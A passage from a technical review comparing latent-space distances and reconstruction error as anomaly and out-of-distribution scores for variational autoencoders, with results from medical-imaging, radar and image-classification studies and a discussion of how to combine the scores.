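### How model selection favours the VAE scores

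For each score in the lesion experiment, Vasilev and colleagues searched over latent size, depth and number of hidden layers, and kept the network with the highest AUROC. Choosing a network by AUROC requires labelled lesions, which someone who trains only on healthy data does not have.

Choosing the best of several networks also inflates the result. If ten networks differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in AUROC, the best would score, on average, about 0.015 above the group's mean. The latent distances beat the raw-data baseline by only about 0.011 on average, and the baseline didn't involve choosing a network.

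The search also means that the scores do not all come from one VAE. On MNIST, reconstruction error comes from a network with 24 latent dimensions and the latent distances from networks with 64, so some of the gap in their results could be due to the networks. Euclidean and Bhattacharyya distance can be compared more directly, because both used 64 latent dimensions on MNIST and 16 on the brain scans.

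A network chosen for how well it detects one kind of anomaly may be a poor choice for detecting another. *Challenges for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (2021) trained VAEs on ordinary particle jets and looked for two unusual types. The settings strongly affected detection, and the best settings for one type were not the best for the other.

### A test on brain tumours

A second medical study, *Improved Slice-wise Tumour Detection in Brain MRIs* (Albu, Enescu and Malagò, 2020), also compares latent distance with reconstruction error on whole image slices, but it defines latent distance differently. It uses one VAE trained on healthy brains and another trained on unlabelled scans of patients with tumours. The healthy-brain VAE first reconstructs a new slice, ideally without the tumour. The other VAE then encodes both the original and the reconstruction, and the score is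 the Euclidean distance between the two encoder means.

This score reached an AUROC of 0.884 when slices with any tumour pixels counted as abnormal, and 0.897 when only slices with more than 150 tumour pixels did. The reconstruction error of a plain VAE reached 0.848 and 0.856, respectively. A stronger baseline, trained to give similar reconstructions when part of the image was masked, scored about 0.02 lower than this score.

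The result supports comparing images in latent space instead of pixel by pixel. It does not show that distance to the training images would work as well, because the detector compares each slice with a corrected version of that slice. Unlike the baselines, the second VAE had also trained on patient scans.

Albu and colleagues repeated the evaluation on five subsets of the test data and found standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.004. The full uncertainty is larger, because any two subsets shared three-quarters of their images and every evaluation used the same networks. Differences of 0.003 are within the noise here too.

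### Mahalanobis distance on radar signals

The most direct test of Mahalanobis distance in a VAE uses radar echoes instead of images. In *Latent-Space Metrics for Complex-Valued VAE Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Radar Clutter*, Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues (2025) trained VAEs on clutter, the unwanted echoes from surroundings such as the sea, so that a ship or other target would be out-of-distribution. These VAEs directly process radar measurements, which are complex numbers.

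The experiment used 10,000 clutter samples for training and 5,000 for validation, and set each detector's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of clutter. It then measured how strong a target had to be, relative to the noise, before each detector found it. Comparing detectors at a fixed false alarm rate is closer to practical use than comparing them by AUROC, which also averages over thresholds that nobody would choose.

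The ranking depended on the data:

| Data | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, Gaussian clutter | Reconstruction error, Mahalanobis, classical detector |
| Synthetic, more irregular clutter | Reconstruction error, classical detector, Mahalanobis, KL |
| Real sea data, average without the zero-Doppler cell | Reconstruction error, classical detector, Mahalanobis, KL |
| Real sea data, zero-Doppler cell | Classical detector, then Mahalanobis ahead of reconstruction error |

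On Gaussian clutter, KL also did worse than Mahalanobis distance. The classical detector estimates the clutter's covariance from nearby measurements.

Radar sorts echoes into Doppler cells by how fast their source is approaching or receding. The zero-Doppler cell holds echoes from sources doing neither, so a slow target there has to stand out from sea clutter. On the real data, reconstruction error was much worse at detecting targets in this cell, while Mahalanobis distance performed significantly better. This is plausibly because the VAE had learned to rebuild strong echoes near zero speed and so also rebuilt targets there. Reconstruction error did not have this problem on the synthetic data.

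KL was the weakest score overall. Rouzoumka and colleagues measured the divergence from a Gaussian fitted to the clutter encodings, not from the prior. The Gaussian is centred on the average encoder mean, but its covariance is only the average encoder variance. It therefore omits the variation in means between clutter samples, which the aggregate encoder distribution would include.

In the earlier example of a heavily used dimension, the average encoder variance is 0.05 and the encoder means have a variance of 0.95. This KL divergence weights a squared difference from the centre by 20, while Mahalanobis distance weights it by 1.05. Familiar samples whose means are far apart therefore get high scores. The choice of reference could explain much of the poor result, so the study is weak evidence against KL divergence in general.

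The comparison with reconstruction error also involves different networks. The reconstruction detector had 12 latent dimensions and the latent detectors had 32, and the KL weight in training apparently differed too (100 against 0.001). With images, a latent score can also still work when a VAE reconstructs the unfamiliar input well, but the scores' ranking on radar data is weak evidence of their ranking on photographs.

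*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using $\beta$-VAE* (2026) also does not test Mahalanobis distance, which it describes as a natural next step for future work. It compares two scores for detecting attacks in network traffic records: reconstruction error and the average Euclidean distance from a record's encoding to the nearest training encodings. The latent distance matched or beat reconstruction error for some choices of beta and of the number of neighbours.

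### Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance on classifier features

Li and colleagues, in their review of 3D applications, note that Mahalanobis distance is often preferred to Euclidean distance. Tests on the features of image classifiers support that preference only in part. Maciejewski and colleagues measured the distance to the closest class centre in four ways and added the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how densely packed the training points are around an image and around its neighbours. These are their AUROCs:

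| Familiar / OOD | Euclidean | Each feature rescaled | Mahalanobis, shared covariance | Mahalanobis, one per class | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | .930 | .866 | .911 | .893 | .930 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | .874 | .863 | .782 | .859 | .872 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | .752 | .859 | .818 | .813 | .835 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | .733 | .698 | .657 | .694 | .734 |
| Mean | .822 | .821 | .792 | .815 | .843 |

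Euclidean distance is best or within 0.002 of the best on three of the four pairs, but clearly worst on the fourth. Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance, the usual choice, has the lowest average. But both versions of Mahalanobis distance detected random noise perfectly, whereas distance with each feature rescaled missed more than half of the noise images for CIFAR-10 at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. LOF has the highest average, which gives some support to scores that use individual neighbours, but it is not far ahead on any pair.

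These classifiers output 2,048 and 1,664 features, so errors in estimating the covariance matter far more than in a VAE's small latent space. In one of Maciejewski and colleagues' simulations, with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points in each of two classes, Mahalanobis distance dropped to an AUROC of about 0.5 while LOF stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 points per class, the two methods' AUROCs were much closer.

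*MahaVar* repeats the comparison on ImageNet, averaging over three classifiers and five OOD datasets. With the feature vectors scaled to length 1, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.878 and Euclidean distance 0.874. Without scaling, Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.802, so scaling the features mattered far more than the choice of distance.

The effect of scaling was uneven across the three classifiers in that average. Unscaled Mahalanobis distance scored 0.871 on each of two classifiers, which implies about 0.665 on the third, a ResNet-50. Scaling raised the ResNet-50 score to 0.871 but raised the other two by only about 0.01. The best method also varied by dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, nearest neighbours scored 0.918, the highest of all the methods in the paper's main comparison, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.908 with scaling and 0.881 without. With CIFAR-100, scaled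 Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbours by 0.828 to 0.784.

Training a classifier with labels tends to pull the features of each class into a compact cluster. A VAE trained without labels isn't pushed to form these clusters, so none of these rankings carries over directly. They do show that the best distance can change with the network, even on the same images.

### Latent distances beside current detectors

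Published results for latent distances in a VAE mostly come from small problems. In the harder image test in *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure*, the familiar data is Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the novel data comes from similar ImageNet classes. By contrast, leading detectors treat all 1,000 ImageNet classes as familiar.

One of these detectors, *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025), does use a VAE, but not its latent space. It cuts images into small patches and trains the VAE together with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real patches from those the VAE reconstructs or generates. The VAE's imperfect outputs serve as examples of slightly wrong images, so training needs no OOD data. At test time only the discriminator runs. It takes 64 patches of the new image, normalises its internal features with statistics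 from those patches alone, and averages the patches' scores.

DisCoPatch, a 25-megabyte model, reached AUROCs of 0.958 on SSB-hard and 0.943 on NINCO, two collections of classes similar to ImageNet's. *MahaVar* averaged 0.730 and 0.869 across its three classifiers on collections with the same names. For blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ImageNet images, the DisCoPatch paper reports 0.955 in its abstract and 0.972 in its results table, compared with 0.913 for the best competitor.

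The latent-distance score had a slightly higher AUROC on NINCO than a nearest-neighbour method using a large classifier (0.943 against 0.937), but a worse FPR95 (0.390 against 0.289). The larger detectors also did better on images that were clearly different from the training data.

DisCoPatch evaluates small image patches, and the DisCoPatch paper attributes the method's success in detecting corrupted images to its sensitivity to fine detail. Some of its advantage on new classes could also come from differences in how the image collections were photographed or processed. Sensitivity to those differences helps detect a changed camera, but is less useful for detecting a new kind of object photographed with the same camera.

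Caetano and colleagues discuss but do not test Denouden and colleagues' autoencoder with Mahalanobis distance, so there is no direct measurement of how much worse latent distances perform. For varied photographs, a VAE's latent space is probably not the best first choice. It remains a reasonable choice for narrower image collections with no labels and no suitable pre-trained network.

### Which score to try first

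Nearest-neighbour Euclidean distance is the best default for a VAE, because it did as well as Bhattacharyya distance and needs less computation. KL to the prior did worse than nearest-neighbour distance on nine of the ten digits and all three patient scans, so it is never the first choice in the table below. Running the same nearest-neighbour search on the raw images shows whether the encoder improves detection, whichever score is used.

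| Situation | Score to try first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, and the shape of the latent cloud is unknown | Euclidean distance to the nearest training means | Digits and lesions, though the gain over raw data was small for lesions |
| Average encoder variance differs widely between dimensions | The same distance, weighted by average encoder variance, then full Bhattacharyya distance | The formulas; experiments show no clear gain |
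| One compact cloud, and storing every training encoding is impractical | Mahalanobis distance to the centre, without collapsed dimensions | Radar data only |
| Labelled classes that form separate clusters | Mahalanobis distance to the closest class, tested against nearest neighbours | Classifier features, where the order varies |
| Unfamiliar content that the decoder is unlikely to rebuild | Reconstruction error | Synthetic radar data and most of the sea data |
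| Short vectors of similar measurements | Full VAE loss alongside nearest-neighbour distance | Three patient scans |
| Varied photographs with many classes | Nearest-neighbour or class-wise distance on pre-trained features | ImageNet results |
| Blur, noise or a change of camera | A patch discriminator such as DisCoPatch | Corrupted ImageNet images; a change of camera is untested |

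## Combining latent distance with reconstruction error

Latent distance and reconstruction error measure different things, so many detectors use both: an out-of-distribution image that scores low on one may still score high on the other. However, the combination can perform worse than the better score alone, depending on how the scores are combined and how informative the weaker one is.

### The four cases

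An OOD image can land near the training encodings or far from them, and the decoder can rebuild it well or badly:

| | Decoder rebuilds it well | Decoder rebuilds it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Near the training encodings | Escapes both scores | Reconstruction error detects it |
| Far from the training encodings | Latent distance detects it | Both scores detect it |

The linear autoencoder from the background section shows all four cases. Its training points lie on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (5, 5), so (1000, 1000) has a high latent distance but a low reconstruction error. The autoencoder reconstructs (1, 5) as (3, 3), the nearest point on the diagonal. That point is in the middle of the training points, so the latent distance is low, but it is 2.8 units from (1, 5), so the reconstruction error is high. The point (1000, 0) scores high on both. Only points on the diagonal between (1, 1) and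 (5, 5) score low on both, and those lie among the training data.

*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) describes the same ideal for images. If the network reconstructs every in-distribution image well, and the latent region those images occupy is known exactly, then no OOD image should both fall in that region and have a small reconstruction error.

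Real detectors only estimate the region of latent space that in-distribution images occupy, and the estimate can include gaps between classes. Bouman and Heskes found a blend of a zero and a one that falls in such a gap but is still reconstructed well. They warn that distances and densities in latent space do not always make up for the failures of reconstruction error.

### Adding the scores in comparable units

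Denouden and colleagues add the two scores after dividing each by its standard deviation on familiar validation images:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{D_M(x)}{s_D} + \frac{\ell(x)}{s_\ell}.$$

Here $D_M(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the image's encoding to the centre of the training encodings, $\ell(x)$ is the reconstruction error, and $s_D$ and $s_\ell$ are the two standard deviations. Setting these standard deviations requires no OOD examples. Subtracting the averages as well is unnecessary because it would lower every image's score by the same amount.

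Suppose the standard deviations are 0.8 for distance and 0.02 for error:

| Image | Distance | Error | Distance / 0.8 | Error / 0.02 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 8.0 | 0.08 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Image B has the lower error but scores higher because its encoding is twice as far from the centre. Without the division, the sums would be 4.10 and 8.08, and reconstruction error would hardly affect them. Even an error of 0.5, or 25 standard deviations, would add less to the raw sum than one standard deviation of distance.

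### Results on single digits

Denouden and colleagues tested this rule on a plain autoencoder, not a VAE. The same rule can be applied to a VAE's encoder means, but the results may differ.

They made each MNIST digit the familiar class in turn and tried ten latent sizes from 2 to 798, which makes 100 networks. (They describe 798 as the size of the input, although an MNIST image has 784 pixels.) The table shows the AUROC for each familiar digit at the latent size where reconstruction error did best:

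| Familiar digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent size | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Reconstruction error | .989 | .999 | .900 | .861 | .932 | .920 | .945 | .932 | .778 | .916 |
| Sum | .991 | .998 | .918 | .912 | .960 | .802 | .956 | .956 | .836 | .946 |

The sum of latent distance and reconstruction error does better than reconstruction error alone on eight digits, with a gain of 0.051 for the digit 3. It loses 0.001 on the digit 1 and 0.118 on the digit 5, but the network for the digit 5 had only two latent dimensions. With 32 dimensions, the sum reaches 0.944 for that digit, which is better than reconstruction error alone at any latent size.

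For the digit 8, the FPR95 falls from 0.998 to 0.625, but the detector still accepts more than 60% of the other digits.

The effect depends strongly on latent size. Averaging the published AUROCs over the ten digits gives:

| Latent size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 798 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | .891 | .902 | .897 | .887 | .855 | .830 | .814 | .823 | .803 | .799 |
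| Sum | .889 | .922 | .934 | .951 | .957 | .959 | .926 | .866 | .813 | .783 |
| Gain | −.002 | .020 | .037 | .064 | .102 | .129 | .112 | .044 | .010 | −.016 |

The gain peaks at 64 dimensions, partly because reconstruction error is a worse score at that size, since a larger latent space lets the network rebuild other digits too. If each score uses its own best size, the gain drops from 0.129 to 0.057 (0.959 against 0.902).

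The gain shrinks beyond 64 dimensions and can reverse. At 512 dimensions, the sum does worse than reconstruction error alone for five digits, and the score for the digit 0 falls from 0.848 to 0.773. At 798 dimensions, the sum does worse for six digits.

The encoder's design may explain this, because its convolutional layers reduce each image to a 7 × 7 grid with two channels, or 98 numbers, before the layer that produces the encoding. If that last layer is linear, the encodings can vary in at most 98 directions, however many dimensions they have. The covariance matrix then has no exact inverse at encoding sizes of 128 and above, and numerical error could dominate the Mahalanobis distance. The peak at 64, the largest size below 98, fits this explanation. Collapsed dimensions pose a similar risk in a VAE, so it makes sense to remove them before adding the distance to another score.

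### The precision–recall columns

Two columns in the same tables appear to be mislabeled. Both report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of detections that are correct, averaged as one moves down the ranking until every image of a chosen "positive" class is found. The column labeled as treating OOD images as positive has values near 0.05. That can't be right, because about 90% of the test images are OOD, so even a random ranking would get about 0.9.

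A value near 0.05 is what a completely reversed ranking gives when the positive class makes up a tenth of the images. If the positive share is $\pi$ and all the positives come last, the area is

$$1 - \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\pi},$$

which is 0.052 for $\pi = 0.1$. The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the MNIST test set, for which the formula gives 0.059, exactly the value in the table at the baseline's best size.

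The column therefore seems to use the familiar digit as the positive class while still ranking the most novel images first. The neighbouring column, labelled as in-distribution, has values of 0.97 to 1.00 at the baseline's best sizes, as would be expected if OOD images were the positive class. The two labels were probably swapped. The AUROC and FPR95 results don't depend on these columns.

### How the ELBO cancels its own evidence

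The negated ELBO also sums a reconstruction part and a latent part, yet it ranked SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the wrong order. Unlike the rule above, it doesn't weight the parts by how much they vary among familiar images.

Suppose the reconstruction part averages 1,500 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of 200, and the KL term averages 50, with a standard deviation of 8. A smooth OOD image has a reconstruction part of 1,400 and a KL term of 90. Its total is 1,490, so it looks slightly more familiar than the average familiar image, whose total is 1,550. But its reconstruction part is only 0.5 standard deviations below average, while its KL term is 5 above. The KL term is strong evidence that the image is unfamiliar, but an ordinary variation in the reconstruction part outweighs it in the total.

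Huang and colleagues saw this dilution on CIFAR-10. For OOD images whose reconstruction errors and latent norms both overlapped those of familiar images, reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.93, the latent norm 0.75, and the ELBO 0.83.

The latent part of the score can also cancel some of its own evidence, because the KL term subtracts the entropy of the encoder's distribution. An encoder that becomes less certain about unfamiliar inputs therefore lowers their scores. Niimi (2026), in *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection*, measured the same effect in a Boltzmann machine, which also has latent variables. Anomalies had higher entropy in all 20 training runs, but dropping the entropy term raised the AUROC on bank customer records by only 0.002.

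Despite these problems, unweighted sums remain in use. *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (2026) adds the KL term to a reconstruction score so that a record with an atypical encoding still counts as anomalous even if it is reconstructed well. Such a sum can work on simple data, as the full VAE loss did on brain scans. In *Latent Space Autoregression for Novelty Detection*, Abati, Porrello and colleagues (2018) found that a VAE's ELBO reached 0.962 with the digit 2 as the familiar class, compared with 0.891 for a denoising autoencoder's reconstruction error.

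### Sums, either-score alarms and second-stage models

Dividing each score by its standard deviation keeps the more variable one from dominating the sum, but an unusually low score can still cancel a high one. If an image is four standard deviations above average in latent distance and four below in reconstruction error, the deviations add up to zero. Low errors are common for smooth or plain images, which are easy to reconstruct.

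An either-score alarm avoids this by using only the larger of the two standardised scores. A second-stage model can instead learn how the two scores are jointly distributed among familiar images and flag unusual combinations. The simplest such model is a Gaussian. If the scores are uncorrelated, fitting one amounts to adding the squares of the standardised scores, so unusually low values also raise the combined score.

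The next table compares the three rules on four images. It assumes that familiar images have independent Gaussian scores, and the thresholds accept 95% of them:

| Distance, error (in standard deviations from average) | Sum (threshold 2.33) | Larger score (threshold 1.95) | Sum of squares (threshold 5.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 0 | 2.2, accept | 2.2, flag | 4.8, accept |
| 1.8, 1.8 | 3.6, flag | 1.8, accept | 6.5, flag |
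| 4, −4 | 0, accept | 4, flag | 32, flag |
| 0, −3 | −3, accept | 0, accept | 9, flag |

The either-score alarm needs a threshold of 1.95 because it rejects a familiar image if either score is too high. With the usual single-score threshold of 1.64 on each score, it would accept only about 90% of familiar images.

Published detectors also differ in how they put the scores on a common scale. Abati and colleagues divide reconstruction error and the negative log-density of the encoding each by its range (maximum minus minimum) on held-out familiar images, then add the results. A single odd image can distort this scaling. If all but one of the validation distances lie between 2 and 5, and a mislabelled image lies at 20, the range grows from 3 to 18 and distance loses five-sixths of its weight.

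Orglmeister and colleagues reduce that risk by using a lower and an upper percentile instead of the extremes. They then combine the latent and reconstruction scores by taking either the larger one or the square root of the sum of their squares. Their VAE is trained with class labels, and its latent score compares the distances to one learned centre per class. They measure reconstruction error with a pre-trained network that approximates human judgements of similarity, and this measure generally detected OOD images better than squared pixel differences did.

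On images from a camera mounted on a train, with people and trains as the familiar classes, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.879 with one latent score and 0.888 with another. Both versions included reconstruction error, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of combining it with latent distance. With MNIST as the familiar data, the combined detector reached 0.999 on similar OOD datasets, better than nearest neighbours on classifier features (0.965). With CIFAR-10 it reached only 0.800, while nearest neighbours reached 0.905. The CIFAR-10 classes blended into each other in the latent space, and adding reconstruction error evidently did not make up for that.

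Two other methods convert the scores to ranks or probabilities. Niimi averages each record's percentile ranks on the two scores, which removes any difference in scale. If a live detector ranks new images against a fixed validation set, though, every image beyond the largest validation score ties at the top. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) converts each statistic to a p-value, the chance that a familiar image would get a value at least as extreme, and combines them by Fisher's method:

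$$-2\sum_i \ln p_i.$$

Two p-values of 0.05 give a total of 12.0, and so do p-values of 0.0025 and 1. If the p-values are two-sided, unusually low reconstruction errors also raise the total.

Second-stage models can take more than two inputs. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) fits a density model to several statistics from a generative model. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes DAGMM, which fits a Gaussian mixture to the latent coordinates and the reconstruction error together, and trains the mixture and the autoencoder at the same time. Using the latent coordinates keeps the direction of an encoding as well as its distance, but the mixture has to be fitted in more dimensions.

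### The likelihood-path method

Huang and colleagues developed a second-stage method specifically for VAEs. They start from the numbers that a VAE computes on the way to its likelihood, which are the means and standard deviations of the encoder and decoder Gaussians. These determine both Gaussians completely. The likelihood compresses them into a single number and can lose evidence in the process, so the method works with a summary of the numbers themselves:

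1. Train a VAE on familiar images.
2. For each training image, compute the reconstruction error $u = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert$, the norm of the encoder means $v = \lVert \mu\rVert$, and the norm of the encoder standard deviations $w = \lVert \sigma\rVert$.
3. Transform each statistic so that its training values follow a standard Gaussian, and remove the correlations between them.
4. Fit a second-stage model to the results. The main choice is COPOD, which scores a point by how far its values lie in the tails of the training values.
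5. Compute the same statistics for a new image and use the second-stage model's output as the score.

The norm $v$ is a proxy for distance to the training encodings because of the shell effect. The detector doesn't need to be given the shell's radius, since the second-stage model learns which norms are typical.

*Inference, Fast and Slow* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024), a later version of the work, compromises on how many statistics to use. Too few would discard evidence, while too many would make the second-stage density hard to estimate.

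With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method reached these AUROCs:

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Mirrored CIFAR-10 | Upside-down CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood path, one VAE | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Likelihood path, two VAEs | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The result on SVHN is excellent, but 0.62 on CIFAR-100 is too low to be useful. The 0.53 on mirrored images is close to guessing, which is unsurprising because a mirrored photograph of a car is still an ordinary photograph.

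The two-VAE version takes the reconstruction error from a VAE with very few latent dimensions and the norms from a VAE with thousands. It did better only on the upside-down images.

These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Huang and colleagues trained VAEs with ten latent sizes and several variants of the objective, and reported the best test AUROC.

### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an OOD image must be far away or badly rebuilt. Write $e(x)$ for an image's encoder means and standard deviations together. The theorem involves these quantities:

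- $M$ is the gap between familiar and OOD images in pixel space, after setting aside a small share of each group so that the rest do not overlap.
- $m$ is the largest reconstruction error of any familiar image, and $M$ must be more than twice as large.
- $K$ and $k$ limit how different two images with similar encodings can be. If the encodings are $\delta$ apart, the images are at most $K\delta + k$ apart.
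- $L$ limits how steep the decoder is. It turns encodings $\delta$ apart into images at most $L\delta$ apart.

The theorem assumes that the limit on the encoder holds, or that the limit on the decoder holds with $L \le K$. For a familiar image $x$ and an OOD image $y$, it then states that at least one of these is true:

$$\lVert e(x) - e(y)\rVert \ge \frac{M-k}{K},$$

$$\text{error}(y) \ge \left(1 - \frac{L}{2K}\right)M - m + \frac{kL}{2K}.$$

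The probability is at least 1 minus the sum of the two shares set aside. The published statement applies the latent claim to the means and standard deviations separately, but the proof supports it only for the means and standard deviations together.

The constants are also too strong if only the decoder assumption holds. Suppose each image is a single number, the encoder multiplies it by 0.9, and the decoder leaves the encoding unchanged. The familiar image is 0 and the OOD image is 1. With $K = L = 1$, $k = 0$ and $m$ close to 0, the theorem guarantees a latent distance of at least 1 or an error of at least about 0.5. The actual values are 0.9 and 0.1. The proof wrongly applies a bound for one especially confusing pair of images to all pairs.

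A simpler result does hold for every pair that lies at least $M$ apart, and it needs only the limit on the decoder. One can get from $x$ to $y$ by way of their two reconstructions, so the triangle inequality gives

$$M \le m + L\,\lVert e(x) - e(y)\rVert + \text{error}(y),$$

and therefore

$$\text{error}(y) + L\,\lVert e(x) - e(y)\rVert \ge M - m.$$

If $M = 10$, $m = 1$ and $L = 2$, an OOD image with a reconstruction error of 3 must be at least 3 units from every familiar image's encoding. An OOD image can be both close to a familiar encoding and accurately reconstructed only if it resembles a familiar image in pixel space or the decoder turns a small latent difference into a large pixel difference.

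This explains why the two scores complement each other, but it doesn't guarantee detection. Nobody knows $M$ before seeing the OOD images, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the constants for a real network are hard to determine. A minimum latent distance is also not enough by itself, because new photographs of the familiar kind lie some distance from every training photograph too. The minimum for OOD images would have to exceed the distances that familiar images normally reach.

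Using norms weakens the guarantee further. Huang and colleagues extend the theorem to norms by assuming that familiar encodings lie close to a spherical shell. But a norm ignores direction, so an OOD image's encoding can have a typical norm even if it is far from every familiar encoding.

### What each statistic adds

Huang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with subsets of the three statistics, still using COPOD as the second stage:

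| Statistics | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Mirrored | Upside-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Norm of means | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Norm of standard deviations | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Both norms | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Error and norm of means | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Error and norm of standard deviations | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
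| All three | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Reconstruction error alone accounts for most of the improvement over the ELBO. It reaches 0.96 on SVHN, even though VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 reconstruct house numbers well, probably because COPOD checks both tails and so also counts an unusually low error as evidence. Including the two norms adds 0.03 on SVHN and on CIFAR-100, and nothing on mirrored images.

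The norm of the standard deviations does surprisingly well, given that the average standard deviation did not rise for unfamiliar images in Catoni and colleagues' experiments. However, those experiments used digits and chest X-rays, and a two-sided score can detect a fall as well as a rise.

The choice of norm and the choice of second-stage detector matter about as much as the extra statistics. Replacing the usual norm with two others, one sensitive to many small values and one to a few large ones, raised the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.99 on SVHN and from 0.60 to 0.62 on CIFAR-100. Using Mahalanobis distance instead of COPOD as the second stage gave 0.99 on SVHN and 0.58 on CIFAR-100.

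Huang and colleagues also split the test images into the four cases, according to whether familiar and OOD images overlapped in latent norm and in reconstruction error:

| Latent norm | Reconstruction error | AUROC, norm of means | AUROC, error | AUROC, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps | Overlaps | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Separate | Overlaps | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Overlaps | Separate | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
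| Separate | Separate | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The combination is at least as good as either score in every row. But the split doesn't isolate the cases cleanly, because the reconstruction error is still much better than the latent norm in the row where only the norm is supposed to separate the groups. In the top row, "overlap" means only that an image's values fall in a range that both groups share, so the 0.99 doesn't show that combining the scores finds images that neither score can detect alone.

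### When combining helps and when it hurts

A simple model shows how good the weaker score has to be. Suppose both scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and OOD images average $a$ higher on the better score and $b$ higher on the weaker one. If the correlation between the scores is $\rho$, their sum has a higher AUROC than the better score alone only if

$$b > a\left(\sqrt{2(1+\rho)} - 1\right).$$

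If the better of the two scores has an AUROC of 0.92, averaging improves on it only if the weaker score has an AUROC of at least 0.72 when the scores are uncorrelated, or 0.85 when their correlation is 0.5. Averaging highly correlated scores gains little because they contain mostly the same information.

Niimi's experiments fit this pattern. On the bank records, an autoencoder's reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.731 over 20 training runs. The Boltzmann machine's energy had an AUROC of 0.713, and averaging the two detectors' ranks raised it to 0.745. A VAE's score was not much weaker, at 0.685, but pairing it with the autoencoder's lowered the AUROC to 0.717. The model above would explain that loss if the VAE and autoencoder scores had a correlation above about 0.6. The other six detectors that Niimi paired with the autoencoder also lowered its AUROC, the worst of them to 0.687.

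The choice of rule affects how much a useless score costs. The next table shows the share of OOD images each rule detects while accepting 95% of familiar ones, again with independent Gaussian scores:

| OOD images differ in | Distance alone | Larger score | Sum of squares | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only, by 3 standard deviations | 91% | 86% | 77% | 68% |
| Both scores, by 2 standard deviations each | 64% | 77% | 72% | 88% |

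Adding the two scores works best when OOD images are moderately unusual in both latent distance and reconstruction error, and worst when only one score is high. Flagging an image when either score is high loses little accuracy in the second case, so it is safer when the kind of OOD image is unknown. A second-stage model makes sense if unusually low scores also suggest that an image is OOD, as they seem to for SVHN.

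Some combinations of scores are poor choices. KL to the prior rated many novel digits as less unusual than familiar ones, so adding it to a better score would often weaken that score. In the radar data, reconstruction error was weak near zero speed, where Mahalanobis distance did better, so a sum of the two could do worse there than Mahalanobis distance alone. Combining scores cannot help when neither detects the difference, as with mirrored photographs.

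## Training an encoder whose distances are informative

Latent distance can identify an unfamiliar image only if the encoder places that image away from the familiar ones. The encoder has to preserve whatever makes the image unfamiliar and keep familiar images close enough together for the difference to stand out. VAE training encourages both on the training images but doesn't guarantee them for new images. The weight on the KL term, the choice of latent dimensions and the use of class labels all affect how well the encoder separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

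### What the objective leaves open

Because training averages the ELBO over the training images only, no term rewards the encoder for placing an unseen image anywhere in particular.

In MNIST, the corner pixels are black (zero) in every training image. In a fully connected encoder, the gradient for a weight is its input value times an error signal, so the gradient for the weights on a corner pixel is always zero. These weights keep their random starting values, or shrink to zero if training penalises large weights. A bright corner in a test image therefore moves the image in a random direction in latent space or does not move it at all, and neither result depends on how unusual a bright corner is. A convolutional encoder uses the same weights at every position, so training does adjust them, but only in response to patterns in the training images.

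Training for reconstruction teaches the encoder to preserve differences among the training images, but not differences that never occur among them. The guarantee from Huang and colleagues in the previous section avoids this problem by assuming that images with similar encodings are themselves similar, including OOD images, but ordinary training does not enforce this.

### How a high beta merges encodings

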